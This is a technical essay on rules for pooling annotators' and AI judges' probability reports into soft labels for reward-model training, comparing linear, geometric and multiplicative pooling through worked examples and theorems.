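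Dietrich also distinguishes information that the group's categories can express from information that they cannot. For example, a rating scale can express "the grade is not 1" but not "the fact-checker reported an error." He argues that groups often face the second kind because they hold collective probabilities about only a few events. This is true of a soft label, which may cover just two categories. Madansky's condition handles such evidence through the likelihood function, so nobody has to add the fact-checker's verdict to the categories.

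A changed guideline may not count as evidence. Suppose a developer adds a rule that responses without a source can score at most 2 on the 3-point scale. The rule changes which grade is correct, but provides no evidence about which grade was correct under the old guideline. One annotator may have noticed that a response has no source and will now give rating 3 a probability of zero. Another may believe it has a source and leave their probabilities unchanged. No common likelihood function describes how both annotators react, so the developer needs new annotations. A memo clarifying what the guideline already meant is closer to evidence, at least if the annotators were unsure of its meaning and interpret the memo in the same way.

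External Bayesianity has little bearing on reports of taste. If 0.9 and 0.5 measure how strongly two annotators prefer one response to another, there is no true category for the fact-check to support. An annotator who learns of an error may like the response less, by an amount that depends on how much they care about accuracy. The argument from updating applies to the rating example only if the response has one correct grade.

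Even for factual questions, using weights that sum to 1 involves an assumption about the evidence annotators started with. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019), it amounts to assuming that the sources are maximally redundant, which tends to make the result too cautious. If two annotators each report 0.8 after consulting separate sources, geometric pooling returns 0.8, so it is just as underconfident as linear pooling.

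### How far the theorems single out the rule

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling with nonnegative weights that sum to 1 is the only externally Bayesian rule. According to Faria and Smith, the theorem covers continuous quantities, so it applies to a reward on a continuous scale but not directly to a 5-point rating. It also assumes that, before the final rescaling, the pooled probability density at each point depends only on the individuals' densities at that point, and that the same formula applies at every point.

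Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, went further and characterized all externally Bayesian rules. If the formula may differ from one category to another but must still use only the probabilities for the category in question, Faria and Smith give the general form as

$$P(k) = c\,g(k)\,P_1(k)^{w_1}\cdots P_n(k)^{w_n},$$

where $g$ is a fixed positive function and the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. For example, $g$ could make every pooled distribution favour low ratings. Unanimity preservation excludes this: if everyone reports the same distribution, multiplying it by $g$ leaves it unchanged only if $g$ has the same value for every category.

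More rules qualify if we drop the restriction to one category at a time. Dietrich and List explain that the weights may vary with the opinion profile, as long as they are the same for any two profiles where shared evidence could turn one into the other. For a yes/no question, shared evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount and leaves the gaps between annotators unchanged. A rule may therefore use these gaps to give less weight to an annotator who is far from the rest.

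The median is one such rule when an odd number of annotators answer a yes/no question. It gives all the weight to the annotator with the middle probability, and shared evidence doesn't change who that is. In the accuracy example, the median is 0.8. If all three annotators read the fact-check, their probabilities fall to 0.27, 0.5 and 0.69, and the median falls to 0.5. Updating the original median of 0.8 on the fact-check also gives 0.5.

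These varying weights don't answer the objection about Daniel and Fang, because they have to be the same before and after any shared evidence, so they can't increase for whoever predicted it. Faria and Smith propose letting the weights differ between the parts of a judgment. Suppose annotators first judge whether a citation is genuine and then, given the answer, whether the claim is accurate. A librarian could have more weight on the first judgment and a chemist on the second. The annotators must agree on how the two questions are related, and new evidence must not change that structure.

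Linear pooling is not externally Bayesian, which is a strong reason to reject it where a developer expects to update on shared evidence. Dietrich argues that this failure is a "death penalty" for linear averaging for anyone who accepts Bayesian updating for groups. External Bayesianity is a weaker reason to choose fixed-weight geometric pooling, because other rules also satisfy it. Dietrich and List consider the additional axioms that single out fixed-weight geometric pooling to be technical and not compelling in their own right, and Faria and Smith call the one-category-at-a-time requirement "strong and rather arbitrary".

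### Zeros and hard labels

If any annotator with positive weight gives a category a probability of zero, the geometric pool does too. Suppose nine annotators each give a probability of 0.99 that a response is accurate, and a tenth submits the hard label "inaccurate", which gives "accurate" a probability of zero. The geometric pool then gives "inaccurate" a probability of 1 for any positive weight on the tenth annotator. Linear pooling with equal weights gives "accurate" a probability of 0.891.

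The pool exists only if at least one category gets a positive probability from everyone. Dietrich calls such profiles coherent and considers coherence plausible because nobody should have grounds for completely ruling out the truth. He also defends the veto, arguing that a rational member who is fully certain of something presumably has conclusive evidence, so the group should adopt that certainty.

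This defence doesn't extend to hard labels, where a zero need not mean the annotator was at all certain. In the study by Collins and colleagues, annotators could explicitly mark categories as impossible. A zero is then closer to a statement of certainty, but one annotator's careless tick would still reduce a category's pooled probability to zero.

To pool hard labels geometrically, a developer first has to smooth them, replacing each zero with a small probability $\varepsilon$. For a yes/no question, a vote for "accurate" becomes $(1-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ and a vote for "inaccurate" becomes $(\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon)$. If seven of ten annotators vote "accurate", the pooled odds are

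$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(7-3)/10}.$$

The choice of $\varepsilon$ has a large effect on the pooled probability of "accurate":

| Smoothing constant $\varepsilon$ | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.635 | 0.620 |
| 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.660 |
| 0.01 | 0.863 | 0.696 |
| 0.001 | 0.941 | 0.700 |
| 0.000001 | 0.996 | 0.700 |

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the linear pool approaches the vote share of 0.7, but the geometric pool approaches 1, the same limit as for a unanimous vote. Adding a tiny constant just to avoid taking the logarithm of zero therefore makes geometric pooling behave almost like majority voting.

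The smoothing constant $\varepsilon$ needs its own justification. If test questions show that annotators' yes/no labels are wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer they give, then it is sensible to set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and give each annotator's chosen answer a probability of 0.9. Without such a record, the table gives little reason to prefer 0.707 to 0.941. Hard labels that express preferences have no error rate to estimate, and the linear pool at least has a clear meaning as a vote share.

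### Splitting and merging categories

Geometric pooling violates eventwise independence because of the rescaling step. In the rating example, both annotators give rating 2 a probability of 0.30, but the geometric pool is about (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). Their disagreement about ratings 1 and 3 lowers the geometric averages for those ratings to about 0.245, while the average for rating 2 stays at 0.30. Rescaling then raises all three averages by the same factor. If the annotators had also agreed about ratings 1 and 3, rating 2 would have stayed at 0.30.

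This is also why splitting "rain" into light and heavy rain changed the pooled probability of "no rain". On the rating scale, merging ratings 2 and 3 into "acceptable" gives that category a probability of 0.69 if done after pooling and 0.71 if done before.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose two annotators each give a probability of 0.5 that a response is accurate, but if it is inaccurate, the first strongly suspects a wrong date and the second a wrong name. For the categories "accurate", "wrong date" and "wrong name", they report (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.05, 0.45). The geometric averages are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15, and rescaling raises "accurate" to 0.625. If each annotator rules out the other's suspected error, reporting (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), the pooled probability of "accurate" is 1 because each error gets zero probability from one annotator, even though both annotators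 think an error is as likely as not.

Splitting a category can lower its total pooled probability but never raise it. The total stays the same only if all annotators with positive weight divide the category in the same proportions. A developer who splits errors into finer categories will therefore tend to make responses look more accurate, even if no annotator's probability of accuracy changes. Developers should fix the categories before seeing the annotations, and should pool only the yes/no probabilities if only the yes/no answer matters.

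Linear pooling is safe for merging categories but not for deleting them. Roche shows that, with geometric pooling, deleting a category leaves the ratios between the remaining ones unchanged, so deleting before or after pooling gives the same result. Suppose a developer establishes that the response in the rating example does not deserve a 1. With geometric pooling, deleting that rating and rescaling gives rating 2 a probability of 0.55 in either order. With linear pooling, rating 2 gets 0.54 if the deletion comes first and 0.46 if it comes afterwards.

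Elkin and Pettigrew note that with more than two categories, only a dictatorship combines eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity, because only linear pooling has the first two properties. For a yes/no question, the median of an odd number of annotators' probabilities has all three without a dictator.

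## Multiplicative pooling: combining independent evidence

Multiplicative pooling multiplies the annotators' probabilities for each category, multiplies the result by the calibrating function $P_0$, and rescales. With a uniform calibrating function, the products in the accuracy example are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accurate:}\quad & 0.6\times0.8\times0.9 = 0.432\\
\text{inaccurate:}\quad & 0.4\times0.2\times0.1 = 0.008
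\end{aligned}
$$

Dividing the products by their sum gives 0.982 for "accurate". Linear pooling gave 0.767 and geometric pooling 0.791, both inside the range of the three reports. The multiplicative pool is higher than the most confident annotator's 0.9.

For a yes/no question, the arithmetic is easier in odds. The reports correspond to odds of 1.5, 4 and 9, whose product is 54, or a probability of 0.982. Multiplicative pooling adds the annotators' log-odds, whereas geometric pooling averages them.

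### Agreement for separate reasons

When annotators have separate evidence, the pooled probability can correctly be more extreme than any of theirs. In the earlier example of two annotators with separate sources, 94% of the responses that both rated at 0.8 were accurate. Multiplying their odds gives 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 0.94. The rule also gives the right answer when one reports 0.8 and the other 0.2 (0.5), and when both report 0.2 (0.06).

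Unanimity preservation rules this out, since it requires two reports of 0.8 to produce 0.8. Dietrich and List find that requirement compelling when everyone has the same information, but not when the information is private. They imagine a panel of climate experts who each start with a much lower probability for an event and raise it to 0.9 on evidence the others haven't seen. Someone who had all of that evidence would be more than 90% sure. Likewise, if separate evidence lowers each expert's probability to 0.1, their pooled probability should be below 0.1.

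Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. They concede that it may look like a defect at first, but argue that it is desirable and that its absence counts against other rules. The example of the two doctors who were 97% and 96% confident in a dosage supports their view. If the doctors relied on separate evidence and began undecided, their combined probability should be about 0.999.

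### Individualwise Bayesianity

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that every annotator receives. Individualwise Bayesianity is the corresponding condition for private evidence. It requires the pooled distribution to be the same whether one annotator updates on the evidence before pooling or the group updates on it afterwards.

The two annotators from the earlier example again start at 0.9 and 0.5, and the fact-check again divides the odds of accuracy by four. This time only the second annotator finds it, so their report drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

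| Rule | Second annotator updates, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.550 | 0.368 |
| Geometric | 0.600 | 0.429 |
| Multiplicative | 0.692 | 0.692 |

Geometric pooling gives the second annotator half the weight, so it counts only half of the fact-check's log-odds when that annotator finds it. Multiplicative pooling counts all of it, whether the update comes before or after pooling. As with shared evidence, Dietrich and List argue that a rule whose result depends on this order is open to manipulation, here by whoever controls when people acquire information.

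They prove that only the multiplicative rules satisfy the condition. It is easy to see that these rules do satisfy it. If annotator $i$ updates on evidence with likelihood function $L$, the product becomes $P_0P_1\cdots(P_iL)\cdots P_n$, and moving $L$ to the end gives the pool updated on $L$.

The other direction starts with any rule $F$ that satisfies the condition. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution, and let $P_0$ stand for whatever $F$ returns when all $n$ annotators report $U$. The proof then replaces the uniform reports one at a time. Updating $U$ on a likelihood function that has the same values as $P_1$ simply gives $P_1$, because multiplying by a constant and rescaling changes nothing. So a first annotator who reports $P_1$ is equivalent to one who began at $U$ and took in evidence of that form. By individualwise Bayesianity, the group could have taken in the same evidence after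 pooling. Writing $\propto$ for "equal after rescaling", this gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
F(P_1,U,\dots,U) &\propto P_0P_1\\
F(P_1,P_2,U,\dots,U) &\propto P_0P_1P_2\\
&\;\;\vdots\\
F(P_1,P_2,\dots,P_n) &\propto P_0P_1P_2\cdots P_n,
\end{aligned}
$$

which is the multiplicative rule. In the accuracy example with a uniform $P_0$, the odds go from 1 to 1.5, then to 6, then to 54.

This result holds even for two categories, where the theorem for linear pooling fails, and it needs none of the extra technical axioms that single out geometric pooling. Its weakness is that its condition is plausible only if the annotators' evidence is separate.

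### Correcting for the base rate

The theorem leaves $P_0$ open. Dietrich and List fix it by asking what the group should believe if nobody has learned anything. Suppose all annotators start from the same prior distribution $p$, which reflects their shared background knowledge. If none of them has private evidence, they all report $p$, and the group should hold $p$ too. The rule therefore has to satisfy $p \propto P_0\,p^n$, so

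$$P_0(k) \propto \frac{1}{p(k)^{n-1}}.$$

Substituting this into the rule gives a more readable form:

$$P(k) = c\;p(k)\,\frac{P_1(k)}{p(k)}\cdots\frac{P_n(k)}{p(k)}.$$

Each ratio measures how far an annotator has moved from the prior, and the prior itself enters once instead of $n$ times.

Suppose 90% of the responses in a dataset are accurate, the annotators know this, and three of them report 0.9 for a particular response. Multiplying their odds gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, or a probability of 0.9986, even though none of them has added any information to the base rate. Dividing by the prior odds twice corrects this, giving odds of 729/81 = 9, or a probability of 0.9.

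The size of the correction depends heavily on the base rate. The same three reports of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 give:

| Base rate of accurate responses | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 |
| 0.6 | 0.960 |
| 0.7 | 0.908 |
| 0.8 | 0.771 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 |

In the last row, the pooled probability is lower than every report because each report is evidence against the response being accurate. Someone who knows that 90% of responses are accurate and still reports 0.6 must have found something wrong with this one, and the report of 0.8 is also below the 90% base rate.

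A uniform $P_0$ sets a base rate that depends on the list of categories. With "accurate" and "inaccurate", the base rate of accurate responses is one half. If a developer splits "inaccurate" into "wrong date" and "wrong name", it becomes one third. Suppose two annotators suspect different errors and report (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.05, 0.45). Pooling their reports with the uniform prior gives "accurate" a probability of 0.847. Correcting the prior to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) lowers this to 0.735. The result should still be above 0.5 if their evidence is separate, because one annotator has found evidence against a wrong name and the other against a wrong date.

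The $p$ in the formula is the prior the annotators used, which may differ from the true base rate and between annotators. For annotators with different priors $p_1,\dots,p_n$, Dietrich and List set $P_0$ proportional to $p/(p_1\cdots p_n)$, where $p$ is the group's prior. They suggest forming $p$ by geometric pooling, since differences between the priors come from reading the same background information differently. If two annotators both report 0.8, but one started at 0.5 and the other at 0.8, only the first has learned anything. Geometric pooling gives the group prior odds of 2, the first annotator's evidence multiplies them by 4, and the pooled probability is 0.889. Dietrich and List admit this is demanding, because somebody has to know everyone's prior. An annotation form that asks only for a final probability does not record the prior.

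### Votes weighted by log-odds

Developers often have only hard labels, whose zeros make the product unusable. Known error rates solve the problem, because they turn a vote into evidence of a definite strength. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives the derivation for a panel of AI judges, meaning language models or reward models that decide which of two responses is better. Suppose judge $k$ is right with probability $a_k$ whichever response is better, and the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. A vote for the first response is then $a_k/(1-a_k)$ times as probable if the first response is better as it would be otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies these factors, so the log-odds add up:

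$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \pm \log\frac{a_1}{1-a_1} \pm \dots \pm \log\frac{a_n}{1-a_n},$$

with a plus for each vote for the first response and a minus for each vote against. This is multiplicative pooling with the base-rate correction, applied to the probabilities that each judge's vote would justify alone.

One judge who is right 90% of the time can therefore outvote two who are right 60% and 70% of the time. With even prior odds, the posterior odds are 9/(1.5 × 2.33) ≈ 2.6, which is a probability of 0.72 for the response that the majority rejected. A judge who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which reverses the vote and makes the judge as useful as one who is right 70% of the time. When judges are equally accurate, multiplying gives a much more confident result than geometric pooling. If ten annotators who are each right 90% of the time split seven to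 three, geometric pooling gives a probability of 0.707, while multiplying gives odds of $9^4$, or a probability of 0.9998.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model of annotator errors is more general. It gives each annotator a table $M_i(l\,|\,k)$, the probability that annotator $i$ chooses label $l$ when the true category is $k$. If the annotators choose labels $l_1,\dots,l_n$, the probability of each category is

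$$P(k) = c\;p(k)\,M_1(l_1\,|\,k)\cdots M_n(l_n\,|\,k).$$

The table can represent skills that a single weight cannot. An annotator might label 80% of inaccurate responses "inaccurate", but only 10% of accurate ones. A label of "inaccurate" from them then divides the odds that a response is accurate by 8, while a label of "accurate" multiplies those odds by 4.5.

The model can estimate these error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. It alternates between computing the probability of each answer from the current error rates and re-estimating each annotator's error rates as if those probabilities were the truth. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a restricted form that gives each language model a single reliability and assumes its errors are spread evenly over the other candidate answers. A language model's new reliability is the average probability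 currently assigned to the answers it gave.

Rozza and colleagues prove that, under the statistical model's assumptions, the pattern of agreement determines every model's reliability if there are at least three possible answers and three models whose reliability differs from blind guessing. This holds even if all the models do worse than chance. With two possible answers, the reliabilities are ambiguous because a panel that is right 80% of the time and one that is wrong 80% of the time produce the same agreements. They tested the method on nine small language models and 1,560 questions. Using reliabilities inferred from agreement gave 76.9% correct answers, compared with 76.2% for reliabilities measured on known answers. The difference is within the noise once they account for variation in fitting.

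Their method also accepts a distribution from each model, estimated from eight sampled answers. It picks the answer with the highest weighted sum of the models' probabilities, as in linear pooling, except that unreliable models can have negative weights. The probability it assigns to that answer is still multiplicative, because the formula exponentiates the sum. In effect, it treats the 72 sampled answers as independent and multiplies their likelihoods.

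### Counting the same evidence twice

If the two annotators in the example had read the same source, the correct pooled probability would be 0.8 whenever both reported 0.8. The product rule would still give 0.941, because its result depends only on the two reported probabilities. If ten annotators had read that source and reported 0.8, the rule would give odds of $4^{10}$, about a million to one, for a claim that is false one time in five.

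A standard way to score such errors is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.693. In the same-source example, a single report of 0.8 scores 0.50, the product of two reports scores 0.62, and the product of ten scores 2.77. Adding annotators who bring no new information therefore makes the soft label worse, and with ten reports it is much worse than always answering 0.5.

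Panels of AI judges show the same pattern. Li's JudgeBench data contain 350 pairs of responses with an objectively correct choice and votes from 38 judges. The log-odds vote chose correctly on 73.9% of pairs, compared with 70.4% for a majority vote. But its log loss was 1.23, compared with 0.57 for the majority vote, and a Dawid-Skene model did even worse at 1.68. When Li pooled only the three most accurate judges with a near-identical Bayesian version of the log-odds vote, the log loss was 0.50. It rose to 0.59 with five judges, 0.80 with ten and 1.22 with all 38. Some of that rise comes from adding weaker judges, but weakness alone shouldn't increase the loss if it is known, because Li proves that an extra judge cannot increase the expected loss when the pooling uses the correct probabilities. Correlated errors are a more likely cause, as many of the judges belong to the same model families.

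Rozza and colleagues found that their language models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. Their method gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.991, but only 76.9% of those answers were correct. They tried modeling a shared "lure", a wrong answer that attracts several language models at once, but this slightly lowered accuracy.

Li's remedy is to fit a correction on pairs with known answers. One simple version multiplies the pooled log-odds by a constant $a$ and adds another constant. With even prior odds and $n$ annotators who report probabilities, $a=1$ is multiplicative pooling and $a=1/n$ is equal-weight geometric pooling, so the fitted $a$ roughly measures how much the annotators' evidence overlaps. In the same-source example with two annotators, $a=0.5$ restores the probability of 0.8. But a single constant cannot suit every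 item if the annotators shared a source on only some of them.

Li reports that a more flexible correction cuts the log loss of the log-odds vote on JudgeBench from 1.23 to 0.016, and argues from such results that developers should keep weak judges and calibrate the whole panel. The 0.016 figure is hard to believe. Each pair where the probability falls on the wrong side of one half adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so an average of 0.016 allows errors on at most 2.3% of pairs. The uncorrected vote was wrong on 26%, and reshaping one pooled probability should not be able to fix nearly all of those errors. The uncorrected figures don't have this problem and are enough to show the danger of multiplying.

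If the shared evidence is known, a developer can remove the extra copies. Suppose two annotators read a common source that multiplies the odds of accuracy by 4, and each then finds a separate source that doubles them. Starting from even odds, both report odds of 8, a probability of 0.889. The uncorrected product is 64, or 0.985, but counting the common source once gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, or 0.941. Dividing 64 by 4, the odds after the common source alone, gives the correct 16 because it treats that source as part of the prior.

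This matters for nearly every annotation project because all annotators read the response. A developer could ask each annotator for a probability after reading the response and again after doing their own research. Suppose two annotators first say 0.6 and 0.7, then 0.9 and 0.8. Geometric pooling of the first reports gives odds of 1.87. The annotators' research multiplied their odds by 6 and 1.71, so multiplying the pooled odds by both factors gives final odds of 19.2, or a probability of 0.951. This is Dietrich and List's formula for different priors, with the first reports as the priors. The formula still fails if the annotators found the same page in their research. When only some annotators share a piece of evidence, Dietrich and List refer to a more complicated recursive rule, and when private evidence is correlated, they accept that individualwise Bayesianity is no longer compelling.

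### Upco and the order of consultation

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, arrive at the product differently, by considering a person who already has opinions and revises them after hearing from others in turn. For example, someone who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning might read a columnist who says 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%. Multiplicative pooling with a uniform calibrating function, which they call upco (from "updating on the credences of others"), gives 73%.

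They argue that the order in which a person consults equally good sources should not matter. The result of repeated averaging depends on the order even for a single question, and the philosopher Gardiner raises this objection against views on which people should move towards those who disagree with them. In the accuracy example, averaging 0.6 with 0.8 and then the result with 0.9 gives 0.8, but averaging 0.9 with 0.8 and then the result with 0.6 gives 0.725. A developer can avoid this by keeping all the reports and averaging them at once, but reports on different, related questions are harder to handle.

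Suppose a developer asks a librarian whether a citation is genuine and a chemist whether the claim is accurate. Using Pettigrew and Weisberg's numbers, the developer starts with these probabilities:

| | Claim accurate | Claim inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Citation genuine | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Citation not genuine | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The librarian gives "genuine" 0.8 and the chemist gives "accurate" 0.6. After each answer, the developer pools it with their own probability for that question, then adjusts the rest of the table by Jeffrey conditionalization, which preserves the proportions within each row for the librarian's question and within each column for the chemist's. With linear pooling, the probability that the claim is accurate ends at 0.592 if the librarian speaks first and 0.627 if the chemist does. With upco it is 0.724 in either order, because the librarian's answer multiplies the two rows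 by 8 and 2, the chemist's multiplies the two columns by 6 and 4, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. Pettigrew and Weisberg credit this half of the result to Field (1978).

They also prove that upco is the only rule that guarantees such agreement, given the following conditions:

- Monotonicity: if one person reports 0.5, raising the other's probability raises the pooled one.
- Uniformity preservation: two reports of 0.5 give 0.5.
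- Continuity: the pooled probability has no sudden jumps.
- Symmetry: swapping the two people's probabilities changes nothing.
- Extensionality: the pooled probability depends only on the two numbers, whatever the question.

Symmetry limits the theorem to people who are equally competent and well informed, as Pettigrew and Weisberg stress. Uniformity preservation is more restrictive than it looks because it excludes the base-rate correction, which divides by a fixed prior at every step. With that correction the order still wouldn't matter, but if the prior were 0.9, two reports of 0.5 would be evidence against accuracy.

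Extensionality hides the problem of shared evidence. If the librarian and the chemist both answered the same question from the same source, upco would count that source twice and give the same wrong answer whichever of them spoke first. Elkin and Pettigrew say philosophers usually define epistemic peers as people who have no private information that gives one an advantage over the other. The product is usually the wrong rule for such peers, since it suits people who are equally well informed about different things.

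The later paper *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, also by Pettigrew and Weisberg, argues that upco is especially suited to matching full Bayesian updating when the opinions concern chances. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) credits Dietrich with showing that in such cases upco effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. For example, suppose two researchers each poll ten users, with no user in both samples, and seven in each sample prefer response A. Starting from a uniform prior, each researcher's opinion about the true share $s$ is proportional to $s^7(1-s)^3$. The product is proportional to $s^{14}(1-s)^6$, which is the opinion of someone who started from the same prior, polled twenty users and found fourteen in favour. It still peaks at 0.7 but is narrower than either researcher's opinion.

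Multiplying the two shares themselves would give 0.845, which neither poll supports. If a developer's soft label stands for a population share, any multiplication should therefore use distributions over the share, never the shares themselves. Strengths of preference shouldn't be multiplied either. If ten annotators each mildly preferred A, at 0.7, the result would be 0.9998, even though none of them reported evidence about a common fact.

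## What pooling fails to preserve: independence, and consistency after rounding

Annotators often judge several attributes of one response, such as whether it is accurate and whether it is concise. An annotator treats two attributes as independent if learning about one would not change their probability for the other. Their probability for both is then the product of the two separate probabilities. Independence preservation requires that if every annotator treats two attributes as independent, the attributes are also independent in the pooled distribution.

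### A link that no annotator reported

Suppose one annotator gives "accurate" and "concise" a probability of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both hold the attributes independent. The first annotator then gives "accurate and concise" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second gives it 0.01. With equal weights, the pools are:

| | First annotator | Second annotator | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
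|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and concise | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Accurate only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Concise only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The linear pool gives each attribute a probability of 0.5. If the attributes were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25, but the pool gives 0.41. Under the pool, the response has an 82% chance of being concise if it is accurate and an 18% chance if it is not. Neither annotator reported such a link, but a reward model trained to predict the four combinations would learn it.

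The link comes from uncertainty about which annotator to believe. By Raiffa's reweighting formula, learning that the response is accurate raises the first annotator's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. That annotator also thinks the response is concise, so the pooled probability of "concise" rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is reasonable if exactly one of the two annotators has the right probabilities. Otherwise, it is odd for a fact-check to count as evidence about length.

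For two annotators with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their probabilities for "accurate" and $b_1$ and $b_2$ their probabilities for "concise". The pooled probability of both attributes exceeds the product of the pooled probabilities by

$$w_1w_2(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2),$$

which is 0.16 in the example. The gap is zero only if the annotators agree on at least one attribute or one of them has all the weight. It is positive when one annotator is more lenient on both attributes, and negative when each is more lenient on a different one. Small disagreements produce small gaps. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, use an example in which one person gives two events 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The linear pool gives both events together 0.365, against a product of 0.3575.

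The link between the labels "accurate" and "concise" is real if the numbers describe a population. Suppose half of a system's users would each call the response accurate 90% of the time and, independently, concise 90% of the time, while for the other half both figures are 10%. Then 41% of verdicts would include both words, so a target of 0.25, the product of the two 50% averages, would be wrong.

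Whether the link between accuracy and concision matters also depends on what the developer trains. A model with one output for each attribute is trained only on the two pooled probabilities of 0.5, so the link doesn't affect it. The link matters when the soft label covers combinations of attributes or a composite such as "accurate and concise".

### Pooling attributes separately

Geometric pooling avoids the problem in this example. If annotator $i$ holds two attributes independent, their probability for a combination is $P_i(a,b)=A_i(a)B_i(b)$, where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are their distributions for the separate attributes. The weighted geometric average is then

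$$\prod_i \big(A_i(a)B_i(b)\big)^{w_i} = \Big(\prod_i A_i(a)^{w_i}\Big)\Big(\prod_i B_i(b)^{w_i}\Big).$$

Each factor depends only on its own attribute, so the attributes are still independent after rescaling. The same argument applies to rating scales with many levels and to any number of attributes, provided that each annotator treats all the attributes as mutually independent.

Five attributes on 5-point scales have 3,125 combinations of ratings. If every annotator treats the attributes as independent, a developer can geometrically pool just 25 probabilities, five for each attribute, and multiply the results. This gives the same distribution as geometrically pooling all 3,125 combinations, with much less work.

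Multiplicative pooling also keeps the attributes independent if its calibrating function treats them as independent. A uniform function does, but a base-rate correction may not. Suppose two annotators share a prior that gives "both" and "neither" 0.4 each and the two mixed combinations 0.1 each. After seeing private evidence, each annotator gives all four combinations 0.25. With the correction, the pool gives "both" and "neither" 0.1 each and the mixed combinations 0.4 each. The attributes are now negatively correlated, although both annotators reported them as independent. This is correct if the annotators' evidence is separate, because each found enough to cancel the positive correlation in the prior, and together their evidence more than cancels it.

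### The independence theorems

Dietrich and List report a 1984 theorem by Wagner that no eventwise independent pooling rule preserves probabilistic independence, except degenerate ones such as dictatorships. The worked example almost proves this for linear pooling. If any annotator with a weight $w$ strictly between 0 and 1 holds the lenient opinion and everyone else holds the strict one, the gap is $w(1-w)\times0.64$, which is above zero.

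Genest and Wagner (1987) proved a broader result. As Pennock and Wellman state it, the theorem covers rules that compute a category's pooled probability, before rescaling, only from the annotators' probabilities for that category. These rules include linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling. With at least five categories, no such rule except a dictatorship preserves every independence the annotators share.

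Geometric pooling can preserve independence between two yes/no attributes and still fall under the theorem, because two such attributes give only four categories and the theorem assumes at least five. If annotators rule nothing out, two uncertain events can be independent only if all four combinations of them are possible. With four categories, each combination is a single category, and the argument above applies. With five, at least one combination contains two or more categories, and annotators may disagree about how to divide its probability among them. Geometric pooling then lowers that combination's total probability, just as splitting errors into finer categories lowered the total probability of an error.

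Suppose two annotators agree that "accurate" and "concise" each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent. They also judge whether the response is helpful. If it is both accurate and concise, the first gives "helpful" 0.9 and the second, who thinks the question needs a long answer, gives it 0.1. In the other three cases they agree about helpfulness. There are now eight categories. The two that make up "accurate and concise" each have a geometric average of

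$$0.25\times\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.075,$$

for a total of 0.15, while each of the other three combinations still totals 0.25. Rescaling gives "accurate and concise" about 0.167 and the others 0.278 each. The pooled probability of each attribute is 0.444, and the product of the two is 0.198, so the attributes are no longer independent. The pool has changed its view of accuracy and concision because the annotators disagree about helpfulness.

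Linear pooling does preserve independence here. The annotators all assign 0.25 to each of the four combinations of accuracy and concision, and linear pooling gives the same result whether categories are merged before or after pooling, so the pooled probability of each combination is also 0.25. Which rule preserves independence therefore depends on what the annotators disagree about.

### Which networks survive

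Pennock and Wellman prove that, with three or more yes/no attributes, no non-dictatorial rule can preserve independence between the attributes on the form if it also preserves unanimity and treats each category separately before rescaling. A developer might be content with this independence requirement, which is weaker than the one in Genest and Wagner's theorem because theirs covers every pair of events, including elaborate combinations of little practical interest. Preserving independence between attributes and treating categories separately together force the rule to be a weighted sum plus a constant. Preserving unanimity removes the constant, which leaves linear pooling, and linear pooling fails to preserve independence even with two attributes. Without the unanimity requirement, a rule that always returns the uniform distribution qualifies, but it ignores the annotators.

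Their positive result concerns Markov networks, diagrams in which lines join attributes that directly depend on each other. Given the values of an attribute's neighbours, the other attributes give no further information about it. If all annotators' opinions fit the same Markov network, so does their geometric pool. A distribution without zeros fits such a network when it is a product of factors, each involving only attributes that are all joined to one another. Geometric pooling raises these factors to powers and multiplies them, which gives another product of the same form. For the same reason, the result extends to multiplicative pooling if the calibrating function also fits the network.

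Suppose every annotator thinks a response's accuracy affects both whether an expert approves of it and whether it passes an automated check, and that the two verdicts are otherwise unrelated. The network then has a line from accuracy to each verdict but none between the verdicts. The verdicts are independent once accuracy is known, and geometric pooling preserves this independence.

The helpfulness example differs because two independent attributes, accuracy and concision, affect a third. Once someone knows that a response is helpful, learning that it is not concise may change the probability that it is accurate. A Markov network therefore needs a line between accuracy and concision. With that line, it cannot represent that the two are independent when helpfulness is unknown, which is the independence that geometric pooling loses.

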